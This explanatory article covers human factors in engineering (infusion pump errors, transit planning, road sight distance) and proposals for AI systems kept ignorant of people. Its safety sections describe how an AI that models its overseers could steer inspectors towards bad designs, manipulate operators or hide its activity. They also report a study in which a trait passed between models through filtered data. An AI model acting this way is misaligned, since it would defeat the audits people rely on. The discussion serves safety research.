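# Human factors knowledge in engineering, medical and scientific problem solving

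## What a technical model without knowledge of people would lack, and why some want one

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people's bodies, perception, thinking and habits affect the systems they use, and of design that takes this into account. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's definition, in *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, covers both the science that studies how humans interact with the other parts of a system and the profession that applies the results to design. Engineers, doctors and experimental scientists all use this knowledge, often without giving it a name. It matters to AI safety because several researchers have proposed AI systems that would be expert in science and engineering but know little or nothing about people. How useful such a system could be depends on how much technical work relies on facts about people.

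Take a request to design an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Much of the answer is physics. If a doctor orders a dose D over a time T, and the bag holds the drug at concentration C, the pump must run at the rate

R = D / (C × T).

The designer then needs a motor and tubing that hold R steady when the temperature, the back-pressure or the thickness of the fluid changes, plus a battery and a sensor for air in the line. None of this requires any acquaintance with nurses. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the pumps, draws the boundary of the machine more widely. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), its guidance to manufacturers, counts the patient and the user as parts of the pump system, along with the tubing and the power cord. That guidance and the FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion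 Pump Problems* give a fair idea of what else a good design has to allow for:

- Some users enter a patient's weight in pounds when the pump expects kilograms. A 70 kg patient becomes a 154 kg patient, and a dose set by weight comes out 2.2 times too high.
- A user who wants "Start Infusion" may hit "Power" if the two keys sit side by side.
- People strike a key twice, or touch the console by accident.
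- They pause the pump and forget to restart it.
- After enough false alarms they stop reacting to real ones.
- A patient at home may tamper with the settings to change the dose.
- Long fingernails wear the print off the keys.

A pump designed without knowledge of these facts could meet every mechanical specification and still kill someone. *Reducing number entry errors* describes a case in which a nurse programmed a pump for 68 mL per hour instead of the 6.8 ordered, and the patient died the next day. The pump had not malfunctioned, but its decimal key needed more force than the digit keys, and nothing on the machine showed that a press had failed to register.

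*Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (ISMP Canada, 2007) examines another case, in which a cancer patient died after receiving 5,250 mg of a chemotherapy drug over four hours instead of four days. The rate was about 1,310 mg per hour instead of 55, which is 24 times too fast. That factor matches the number of hours in a day, and one of the clinic's first remedies was to remove a figure in millilitres per 24 hours from the pharmacy label. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, found 16 causal factors behind the death. It also found seven similar cases elsewhere, all fatal.

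Both deaths followed a use error, which is an action or failure to act by a user that leads to a result the designer or user did not intend. Designers who know a lot about people also miss such errors. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) warns that nobody can anticipate many of them until someone simulates the use of the device and watches what happens. An AI system should therefore be compared with an ordinary design team, which also misses some use errors.

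A human model is any representation inside an AI system that predicts what people do, think, want or approve of. A human-blind model is an AI system that is competent in technical subjects but whose developers have kept it from learning about people. It is one kind of domain-restricted AI, a system whose developers limit its training or operation to chosen subjects, such as physics or mathematics. Separability is how much competence in one subject remains without knowledge of another. It can differ within a single job. If a human-blind model chose the pump's motor as well as any other model would but laid out the keypad badly, separability would be high for the motor and low for the keypad.

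### Four grades of knowledge about people

Facts about people range from the width of a finger to a private intention. Sorting them into four grades, by how much of a person they describe, makes it easier to see what a technical problem needs.

The first kind of knowledge is measurements of the body, such as size, weight, strength and reach. For example, to set the force required to press a key like the decimal key in the fatal case, a designer needs to know how hard fingers normally press. A force gauge can measure this without any guess about what the nurse is thinking.

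The next category is statistics on how quickly and accurately people act. *Unreliable numbers* gives a laboratory estimate that people enter about 3.5% of numbers incorrectly on conventional numeric keyboards without noticing. If that rate held at the bedside and entries were independent, ten entries would contain at least one unnoticed error about 30% of the time (1 − 0.965¹⁰). Hospital staff may well do better or worse than people in a laboratory. Still, a designer can act on such a figure without a theory of why people make these errors, for instance by making the pump require a second entry.

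Behaviour shaped by incentives and habits is harder to put in a table because it changes when the design does. Modern infusion pumps warn the user when a programmed dose falls outside set limits, and users can dismiss most of these warnings. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Clinicians overrode 3,695,463 of the 3,831,714 warnings they could override (96.4%), so an engineer who assumed that warned users stop and check would be wrong nearly every time.

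The authors work for a pump manufacturer, and their data end in 2020 and cover one make of pump. The records give no reasons for the overrides, many of which may have been correct, because the software also warns about large changes of rate that clinicians often make on purpose. Such warnings partly explain the habit of overriding. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which intensive care staff faced an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour from all devices, and only 7.6% of the pump alarms pointed to a real problem. People who hear about twelve false alarms for each real one learn to silence them. Adding another alarm could therefore make matters worse, even though it seems the obvious fix.

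A model without knowledge of people would also lack an understanding of beliefs and intentions. The hazards in the FDA's guidance include a user who believes that an infusion is running when it is not. The FDA's collection of reported problems includes a screen that warned of too little drug in the syringe and then told the user to press "confirm". It was unclear whether the key would acknowledge the warning or accept the settings. To catch that fault in advance, a designer has to work out how a nurse would interpret the screen. To anticipate a patient tampering with a pump at home, the designer has to think about what the patient wants.

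The grades overlap. The same ignored alarm can be described as a percentage in a log, a habit on a ward, or one nurse's belief that this alarm is false like the others. But the grades have very different implications for safety. A list of finger widths is hardly a human model, and an error rate is a very limited one. A system that can work out what a nurse believes has a full human model, and that ability is what worries the researchers who would rather build without it.

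### The safety case for leaving people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described a system of this kind in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks its user sets. The behaviorist version models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models permits. It could still understand material objects and technology extremely well, and Yudkowsky thought that would be enough for some very important achievements.

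Yudkowsky worried that an AI with a good psychological model of its programmers could manipulate them, and that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, a possibility called "mindcrime". He also worried that the AI might model distant superintelligences, or understand its own workings well enough to improve itself. He called the restriction very severe, and expected most of the other problems of controlling such a system to remain.

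A commenter on the entry is blunter, and would find it shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also doubts that doing so would make the AI much safer, arguing that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw, which will probably show up in some other way. This is a strong objection to using human-blindness to make a system with bad goals safe. It is a weaker objection to the next argument, which concerns the people who check the system's work.

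Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made that argument in 2019, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine developers using an advanced AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The developers run it on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think the developers' trust in the designs should depend on whether the system contains a model of human approval. If it does, it may have found bad designs that appeal to the inspectors. They compare this to a student who prepares from past tests: as the score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject. They describe the problem as the loss of an independent audit.

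Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, turns the argument into numbers. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the inspectors". Then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)].

Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, every good one looks good, and 10% of the bad ones look good too. A design that passes inspection is then good with probability 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%. Now suppose the system has a model of the inspectors and 80% of its bad designs look good. The probability falls to 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. These figures are invented, but the argument depends on how much more often bad designs look good when the system has a model of the inspectors. One objection is that a system that understands passengers may design better transit, which would raise the share of good designs. With these figures, that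 share would have to rise from 50% to 89% for a design that passes inspection to be as likely to be good as it was without the human model.

Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. If the developers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, the process still tends towards outputs that pass their review. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this, but consider the pressure weaker than when the system itself searches for approval.

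Kumar and Garrabrant's second reason is the risk from bugs. If a programming mistake left a system pursuing some objective without limit, they would rather the objective were abstract, such as puzzle solving, than tied to human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which makes a system that correctly represents what people want minimise it. This reason also covers manipulation. A system that can predict its operators' mistakes can much more easily hide its activity from them or find a loophole they overlooked, and a small change could turn a design that models people accurately into one that uses the model against them. They also mention mindcrime, and the chance that predicting agents could lead a system to contain agents of its own, though they consider that extra risk small.

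They did not consider any of this decisive. They wanted more practical research on systems without human models, and listed reasons it would be hard, including that useful tasks tend to involve people.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, includes a more specific version of the idea called "STEM AI". A model would be trained purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Researchers would then use transparency tools, which let them examine the model's internal workings, to make sure that it is not modelling anything else. Hubinger expected such a system to be much less able to trick people than one with a complex model of human behaviour. Yudkowsky defined his genie by what it must not model, whereas STEM AI starts from the training material and adds an inspection to catch anything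 the model has inferred beyond it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, which the research organisation LawZero is developing. The design removes goals but keeps knowledge, so it is not human-blind. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a predictor meant to model the whole world, including how sociological groups interact. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a variant called "Engineer AI" that would produce only engineering devices, with proofs that conventional software can check. It would still need enough common ground with its user to discuss what the device is for.

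### Keeping people out of the training data

Kumar and Garrabrant remarked that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models are trained on human text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. People wrote most of that text, largely about themselves and each other, so the model learns a great deal about them.

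The most direct way to try to build a human-blind model is pretraining data filtering, which means removing chosen material before training begins. Developers first pick a forget domain, which the model should not learn, and one or more retain domains, which it should. For a human-blind model, the forget domain would include psychology, fiction, biography, advice columns and most social media, while the retain domains would be physics, mathematics, chemistry and engineering. Developers then score each document for forget-domain content with a keyword list or a small trained classifier, discard everything above a threshold, and train a new model from scratch on the rest. The appeal over later methods, such as training a finished model to refuse certain questions, is that the model never learns the removed material, so a clever prompt should recover less of it, though how well this works in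 practice has to be tested by experiment.

A stricter filter removes more material about people, but it also discards more useful engineering text that happens to mention them. Even a filter that caught 99% of a billion pages about people would leave ten million in the collection. The developers must also decide how much text to filter at a time. An infusion pump manual may give the flow rate equation on one page and a warning about confused nurses on the next, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove both.

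## Whether a technical task can be stated without describing people

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but requests can also contain facts about people. Someone has to tell the model what to build, within what limits, and how they will judge the result. If those instructions always described people, giving a human-blind model useful work would mean teaching it some of what the filter had removed.

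### Taking the transit task apart

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that it seems difficult to specify a city transit system for people to ride without modelling people at all. Still, a task statement has an objective, constraints and an acceptance test, and these depend on people to different extents.

Suppose the developers want the quickest journeys they can get for a fixed budget. Their objective might be to minimise

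Σ q_ij × t_ij,

where q_ij is the number of people who want to travel from district i to district j, t_ij is the time the trip takes, and the sum runs over every pair of districts. The demand figures obviously describe people. The travel times look like mechanics, but they include waiting, which passengers dislike more than riding. Transport planners often count a minute at the stop as two minutes on board.

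The weight given to waiting time can change which design is better. A city could serve a route with an express bus that leaves every 20 minutes and takes 20 minutes, or a tram that leaves every 4 minutes and takes 30. Passengers who turn up at random wait half the interval on average, so the bus is faster, at 10 + 20 = 30 minutes against 2 + 30 = 32 for the tram. If waiting counts double, the weighted totals are 40 for the bus and 34 for the tram, so the tram is better. But few people turn up at random for a bus that runs three times an hour. If they check the timetable and wait only 4 minutes, the bus total falls to 28 and the bus is better again. A human-blind model could do this arithmetic but could not determine which result applied to the city.

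Bridge strength, tunnelling costs and motor power have nothing to do with passengers, but other constraints on a railway do, such as step heights and door widths. Trains with standing passengers often have to brake well below the point where the wheels would slip, so that they do not fall. Most of these passenger-related limits come from measurements of the body, and a developer can state each one as a single number.

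In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, a design passes if the developers approve of it. They could instead use a formula, such as requiring a new network to cut Σ q × t by 10% on cities the system has not encountered. A computer can apply that rule without anyone's opinion of the design, but the rule still depends on the demand figures and the waiting weight.

If the developers deleted everything about people from a rail-planning task, very little worth building would remain. The solver would minimise cost by building nothing. If the developers required it to connect every station, and lines could meet only at stations, it would lay the shortest track that did so. For four stations at the corners of a square 10 km on a side, that track would follow three sides, because the fourth would add cost without connecting another station. Two neighbouring stations would then be 30 km apart by rail, and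 only passengers' wishes could justify building the missing 10 km of track.

The developers would do much better to give the solver the numbers without labels: a table of demand, a weight of 2 and a list of limits. The solver would then have a well-posed network design problem and could not tell from the request that the numbers referred to passengers, although whoever wrote the table would still need to know about people.

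Kumar and Garrabrant say that avoiding human models requires humans, or systems that do not model humans, to translate useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to people. They consider this difficult because explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about, and they found it hard to see how anyone could automate the translation without modelling humans.

The transit objective has such a gap. Suppose that closing a village station saves 10,000 commuters two minutes each and delays 50 villagers by an hour each. The commuters gain 20,000 minutes and the villagers lose 3,000, so the solver's plan closes the station. The planners might agree, but they would probably want to make that decision themselves, and they will not know about it unless they check the plan. A model with knowledge of people could have flagged the closure for them to decide.

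### What an unlabelled problem gives away

Removing the labels does not remove all the information about people, a problem Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models. They note that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. For example, composers of chess problems consider it crude to open a solution with a capture or a check, so a solver trained only on composed problems could learn to try other moves first. It would have learned something about composers' taste without reading about them.

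The transit table would reveal more. If the developers list demand by hour, it will peak twice a day on five days out of seven. A capable solver could infer that whatever it is moving has a daily routine and a weekly rest. Kumar and Garrabrant also point to research by Rohin Shah and colleagues on inferring human preferences from the state of the world after people have acted in it. In one of the Shah group's examples, an unbroken vase in the middle of a room is evidence that the people there have been walking around it.

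Data can also carry information that inspectors cannot recognise. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* reprints the abstract of a 2025 study by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They gave a language model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers filtered out every reference to it. The parallel with human puzzle-makers is loose, because a model wrote the numbers and the effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. But the study does show that if a human reader judges a dataset unrelated to a subject, this is weak evidence that a model cannot learn about the subject from it.

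How much such leaks matter depends on what leaks. A daily routine is very different from a planner's beliefs, and knowing it would hardly help a system get a bad design past a planner. In a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant used mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, as a rough gauge of human modelling. Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, thought this would count too much as human modelling and suggested counting only the information that remained after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was not the right measure, and said that the right concept might not exist yet.

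### How much human modelling a task needs

*Thoughts on Human Models* presents a binary choice in which developers should model humans very well if that is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, preferred a scale of human modelling from 0 to 10. In Shah's view, a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A physics system would be near the bottom and a marketing system near the top, even if developers trained both in the same way.

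Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback also matters. A trainer who scores only results, such as whether a solution satisfies an equation, reveals little about people, but one who also comments on how the system reached its answer reveals something about how people reason and what they find convincing. Shah, who had not appreciated this before the conversation, accepted it and guessed that such comments would increase the human information in a physics system tenfold but in a marketing system by only about 1%.

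Shah's numbers are made up but consistent with each other. If the comments add 9 units of human information, a physics task that started with 1 unit ends up with ten times as much, while a marketing task that started with 900 gains only 1%. In this picture the comments add a roughly fixed amount, so they matter most in the systems that started with the least. A developer who wants a physics system that knows nothing about people would therefore have to grade its answers and leave its reasoning alone, which would give the developer less control over how it reasons.

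Garrabrant and Shah disagreed more about what is worth trying than about what is possible. Garrabrant thought it plausible that a system could do superhuman physics without human models, that such a system would be easier to make safe, and that it would be powerful enough to matter. Garrabrant did not think all three were likely to be true together, but thought the chance was high enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim. Shah agreed that AI could do some superhuman science without modelling people, but would have bet against training a good general scientific reasoner that way. Shah's reason was that people already know how to reason, and a system that could not learn from them would need something like a rerun of evolution to learn how. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

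Garrabrant suggested avoiding the problem by converting engineering into mathematics. Perhaps researchers could turn parts of building a quantum computer into questions with checkable answers, which a system could then learn to solve by practising against itself, as game-playing programs do. Garrabrant admitted not knowing how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner. The strongest general models have since learned from human writing, as Shah expected. This is evidence that learning from human writing is easier, but it does not show that the mathematical approach is impossible.

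### Octopus engineers and the chip factory

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, has proposed a much stricter test of whether a task is free of human information. Under his test, developers would train a system only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of organic silicon compounds built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and incorrect picture of the atom.

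The test works because of Bayes' rule. Write D for the training inputs. A system that compares our universe with the alternative should update its odds like this:

odds after D = odds before D × P(D | our universe) / P(D | other universe).

If D is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Greater intelligence does not help, because the inputs contain no evidence that distinguishes the two cases. Games of Go that a program plays against itself pass the test. Davidad suggested that a simulator of rigid objects with random shapes would be somewhat less safe but more useful for engineering. The large collections of web text and video that developers usually train on fail the test completely.

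The system must also be unable to pick up information from the computer it runs on, so davidad would remove its access to clocks, networks and random numbers. One reader objected that even the rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic reveal something about the machine. Davidad thought that at least 10% of alien computers would share one of these oddities, so observing it would give at most log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of evidence about where the system is, but the reader was worried about many such details adding up.

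In December 2022, Noosphere89, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, took up the idea and argued that human technology is a fairly safe subject, much like Go. Noosphere89 added that developers might also safely let an AI know about the human economy, as long as it stayed out of politics and social life.

A commenter replied that this contradicted davidad's test, since an economy of undersea octopuses would have a very different clothing industry, and a universe with different atoms would have a different chemical industry. The commenter argued that to design a faster computer chip, an AI would need to know in detail how present factories work, what tools are available and how the software that runs on chips behaves. It would also need an English description of what counts as a working chip, and preferably a conversation about the trade-offs. A fully capable AI could also be expected to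 design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The commenter thought that only a few very narrow slices of this work would be the same in another universe. Noosphere89 conceded that the loss of performance might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments on how much a restricted system could do.

The objection shows that the strict test has drawbacks, but it is less damaging to the idea of a human-blind model, because davidad's test rules out much more than knowledge of people. Davidad also wanted to keep an AI from learning virology and biochemistry, which is why the other universe has different atoms. Developers worried only about psychology could keep the octopuses and restore the real laws of physics. The electrical properties of silicon would then pass the test, since octopuses would measure the same values. The standard 300 mm width of a silicon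 wafer would fail because it comes from the history of one industry, even though it reveals almost nothing about anyone's mind. Permits and negotiations would still be excluded.

### Answers that need no human judge

Predicting the shape of a protein is one of the clearest examples of a technical task that can be stated without describing people. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. The input is the sequence of amino acids and the output is a set of positions in space. In CASP, a regular contest for prediction methods, the organisers withhold shapes that laboratories have recently measured and compare each prediction with the measurement. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).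 A prediction with 80%, 92%, 98% and 100% would score 92.5. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in the 2020 contest.

That calculation doesn't depend on anyone's approval. AlphaFold also learned from protein sequences and measured structures rather than from prose, and Shah cited it to Garrabrant as proof that superhuman science is sometimes possible without human models. It would fail davidad's strict test, because facts about proteins are facts about life on Earth. The data also slightly reflect human choices, because biologists favoured proteins that interested them or crystallised easily.

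Mathematics needs even less description of people when the proof is formal, meaning that every step is written in a language a computer can check. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof in October 2026. It showed that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, and the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. The checker accepts a proof if each step follows from the ones before it, so the result would be the same in the octopuses' universe.

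A proof like this still needs human readers, because a checker cannot determine whether a formal statement captures the question that physicists meant to ask. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted the result. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), writing for the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. Giving credit is part of writing a good mathematics paper, but a system could satisfy the checker without any knowledge of this custom.

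A proof from a general model is poor evidence for human-blind models, because the general model learned from human writing. The proof shows that a computer can check the answer without reference to people, but not that a solver could find it without learning from human text. The model may have drawn on textbooks, arguments between mathematicians, or habits of explanation picked up from subjects far from mathematics. Finding out whether it needed them would require training a comparable model without them. AlphaFold and self-taught Go programs learned without human text, and their results can be checked without reference to people, but each works in one narrow subject.

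Hubinger, who described the "STEM AI" proposal, thought narrow problems of this kind could be enough to make such a system worthwhile. By working on protein folding and nanotechnology, it might bring larger economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI, as well as cures for major diseases. Hubinger also thought the restriction could severely limit the system's uses. It could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about humans. New technology from a STEM AI might also make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggested steering the system towards projects that could help indirectly, such as emulating a whole human brain in software, but was unsure that this would work.

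### When a part can be solved alone

One reader of Hubinger's proposal conjectured that useful science always needs a human perspective, so a STEM AI would either model people or be bad at STEM. Protein folding is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, while tasks like buying land for a chip factory support it. Most engineering falls between these two examples.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a more precise way to think about such cases. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. One of his examples is a building with insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. An engineer who wants to predict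 one cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes can ignore the other rooms. Over a longer period, the engineer has to include them but needs only the average temperature of each room.

An engineer can solve the technical part of a task alone when few quantities in it depend on people, mistakes about those quantities do little harm, and someone can state their values in advance.

Suppose a transit planner has to decide how often trains should run. Each departure costs c, q passengers arrive per hour at random times, and an hour of a passenger's waiting is worth u. If H is the interval between trains in hours, the total cost per hour is

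c/H + u × q × H/2,

and the best interval is H = √(2c / (u × q)). With c = $200, q = 600 and u = $20, trains should run every 11 minutes. The people in this problem have shrunk to two numbers, much like the average temperature of the room next door.

If the planner forgets that passengers dislike waiting and sets u at $10, the formula gives 15.5 minutes and the true cost rises by only 6%, so human-blindness would do little damage here. If the planner underestimates both u and q by half, the errors compound and the cost rises by 25%, so it helps to have few links. If demand is ten times what the planner assumed, the cost is 74% higher than it needed to be. The equation is the same in each case, so the planner cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether the technical part is safe to solve separately. That also depends on how wrong the figures about people could be.

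Links can also grow stronger over time. Another of Hubinger's readers recalled an argument from the physicist David Deutsch that nobody can predict the planets' paths into the far future without predicting civilisation, which may one day move them. An astronomer predicting those paths over the next century can safely ignore this, but the link already matters for at least one asteroid. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. A forecast that included gravity but not NASA's decision would have been wrong by about half an hour per orbit.

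The chip factory involves some tasks that can be stated without describing people and others that can't. To work out how light travels through the machine that prints circuits on silicon, a solver needs the wavelength, the shapes of the mirrors and the size of the pattern, all of which an engineer can write down beforehand. The price of the land depends on what its owner believes about the buyer and may change as soon as the buyer makes an offer, so the engineer can't list it as a fixed number.

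## Body, perception and reaction-time figures in engineering formulas

A landowner's asking price may be impossible to write down in advance, but engineers turned many other facts about people into fixed numbers long ago. Those numbers now sit inside formulas and look like part of the physics. Road design has a good example. Drivers need to see far enough ahead to stop before they hit something, and AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets*, the standard American manual, tells designers how far that is. (AASHTO is the association of state highway departments, and engineers call its manual the Green Book.) The formula for stopping sight distance, in feet, is

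SSD = 1.47Vt + 1.075V²/a,

where V is the speed in miles per hour, t is the time in seconds between seeing the obstacle and braking, and a is the deceleration in feet per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

The 1.47 converts miles per hour to feet per second, and 1.075 is half the square of the same conversion. Baystate Roads Program's *Stopping-Sight Distance* (2004), a technical note for local road departments, wrongly attributes part of these two numbers to the height of the driver's eye. The human figures are in t and a. A reader who sees only the formula is unlikely to be able to tell which numbers came from people, since even a training programme for road engineers got this wrong.

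### Stopping at 60 miles per hour

The usual values are a reaction time of t = 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of a = 11.2 ft/s². At 60 mph, the car travels 1.47 × 60 × 2.5 = 220.5 ft before braking and 1.075 × 60² / 11.2 = 345.5 ft while braking. The total is 566 ft, which *Sight Distance*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's design manual, rounds up to 570 ft.

A human-blind model that included mechanics but not reaction time would set t to zero and get 345.5 ft, which is 39% too short. Its braking calculation would be correct, but a driver who first saw a stalled car 345.5 ft away and took 2.5 seconds to start braking would hit it at about 48 mph.

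The error grows when the designer uses the distance to shape a hill. The top of a hill hides the road beyond it, so engineers join the uphill and downhill slopes with a long, gentle curve. If A is the change of slope in percent, S the required sight distance, h₁ the height of the driver's eye and h₂ the height of the object ahead, the length of the curve is

L = A × S² / [100(√(2h₁) + √(2h₂))²],

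as long as the curve is longer than the sight distance. With the standard heights of 3.5 ft for the eye and 2 ft for the object, the bottom of the fraction is 2,158. Each percent of change then needs S²/2158 feet of curve, which is about 151 ft when S is 570 and about 55 ft when S is 345.5. Because the formula squares the distance, a 39% error in sight distance has become a 63% error in the curve. A road that climbs at 4% and descends at 4% would get a crest about 440 ft long where it needed about 1,200. The mistake would even look like good engineering, since a shorter curve usually means less digging.

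### Which driver the road is for

These constants cover most drivers, not just the average one. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports four sets of braking experiments in which drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected object, and 95% of them responded within 2.0 seconds. The 2.5-second standard is therefore long enough for nearly everyone. The Federal Highway Administration's guide *Engineering and Technical Concepts* puts the standard eye height at the 5th percentile, so 95% of drivers' eyes are higher. TxDOT estimates that about 90% of drivers brake harder than 11.2 ft/s².

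Designers use the unfavourable end of each range, and the geometry determines whether that is the low or the high end. A driver who sits low sees less of the road beyond a crest. Where a road dips under a bridge, the bridge blocks the upper part of the view, so designers check the sight line of a truck driver with an eye height of about 8 ft. A human-blind model could work out which end matters in each case if it had the whole range of eye heights.

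FHWA estimates that an average driver, who reacts in 1.1 seconds and brakes at 17.7 ft/s², needs only about 320 ft to stop from 60 mph. The standard distance is about 250 ft longer to allow for drivers who react more slowly or brake more gently. Measurements alone could not determine how many of those drivers the road should protect, so somebody had to decide, taking into account the cost of earthworks. In Greece, designers use a reaction time of 2 seconds, half a second less than in the United States, though presumably Greek drivers are no quicker. Greek designers also calculate with the speed that 85% of drivers stay below, which is usually higher than the design speed and makes up some of the lost distance.

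The deceleration figure mostly reflects how drivers brake, rather than the properties of tyres and asphalt. It is 11.2 ft/s², or about 35% of the acceleration of gravity (0.35 g). FHWA notes that most cars can brake at 0.7 g or better in an emergency, and at 0.4 g on a wet road even with bald tyres. FHWA's *Elements of Design* records that a rate of deceleration replaced the friction factor in the Green Book's braking term. According to TxDOT, drivers can still steer on a wet surface at this rate. Drivers also tend not to use all the available friction. The National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025), a chapter of a human factors handbook for road engineers, puts the average at 54% on wet roads with standard brakes.

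A model that assumed a deceleration of 0.7 g, because cars can brake that hard, would calculate a braking distance of 172 ft at 60 mph. If it also left out reaction time, its answer would be 30% of the correct one, even though the mechanics were correct.

Comfort enters road design in a similar way. On a bend of radius R feet, the speed, the banking e in percent and the sideways friction f are related by

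0.01e + f = V² / (15R).

For a bend taken at 60 mph, designers commonly allow a side friction factor of 0.12, so a bend with 6% banking needs a radius of about 1,330 ft. With a factor of 0.4, which wet tyres can often supply, the radius would be about 520 ft. Designers use the lower value so that people in the car don't feel thrown sideways. FHWA traces it to experiments on blindfolded passengers in the 1940s, and adds that cars have changed so much since then that the results may no longer apply.

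The speed V also depends partly on driver behavior. FHWA reports that drivers routinely take bends faster than the design speed. A driver going 70 mph on a road designed for 60 mph needs 730 ft to stop.

### Checking the constants against real driving

*Evaluating Relationships between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes* (Wood and Zhang, 2021) notes that the American constants come from mid-1990s experiments that lacked the distractions of ordinary driving. *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance and Vertical Curve* (Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) checks the constants against reaction times and braking rates from crashes and near-crashes in a naturalistic driving study, in which instruments in volunteers' cars recorded everyday trips. It also provides new data on the heights of headlights, taillights and drivers'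 eyes.

Megat Johari and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a reaction time and a braking rate at random from the recorded ranges and calculates the stopping distance, to see how often it exceeds the standard. They concluded that current policy is relatively conservative and that several of the parameters have changed since the 1990s.

*Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) gives figures from the same research project, whose driving study covered more than 3,400 drivers and 5.4 million trips. At 60 mph, only 3.2% of the simulated stops needed more than the standard 570 ft, but the worst 1% needed 691 ft or more. Reaction times averaged 1.26 seconds, close to the 1.14 seconds in the older experiments. They varied much more, however, with a standard deviation of 0.93 seconds instead of 0.20, a difference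 that comparing only the averages would miss.

*Acceleration, Deceleration and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design of Highways* (Savolainen, Gates and colleagues, 2023) recommends a reaction time of 2.2 seconds and, on rural and high-speed roads, a deceleration of 11.8 ft/s². The stopping distance at 60 mph would fall to 525 ft. The paper also recommends raising the eye height to 3.75 ft because more people now drive taller vehicles. Its draft wording for the next Green Book cuts the minimum crest curve length at 60 mph from 151 ft to 123 ft per percent change in grade. Taillights are also higher now, but the draft keeps the object height at 2 ft because drivers have to stop for things other than cars.

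The evidence for shorter distances is not conclusive. Wood and Zhang used data from the same driving study but compared crashes with similar near-crashes. The drivers who crashed took about half a second longer to react on average and braked slightly less hard, and the resulting models pointed towards longer design distances. Whether the present standard is conservative depends on how much weight a designer gives to the drivers who did not stop in time.

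Crash records suggest that sight distance matters where it is short. On the freeway segments that Savolainen and colleagues examined, there were 0.43 crashes per million vehicle-miles where drivers could see no more than 495 ft ahead, and 0.25 where they could see about 1,010 ft. Most of the decrease occurred by 645 ft. Roads with short sight distances may also be worse in other ways, so sight distance probably doesn't account for all of the difference.

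### How heavy a box may be

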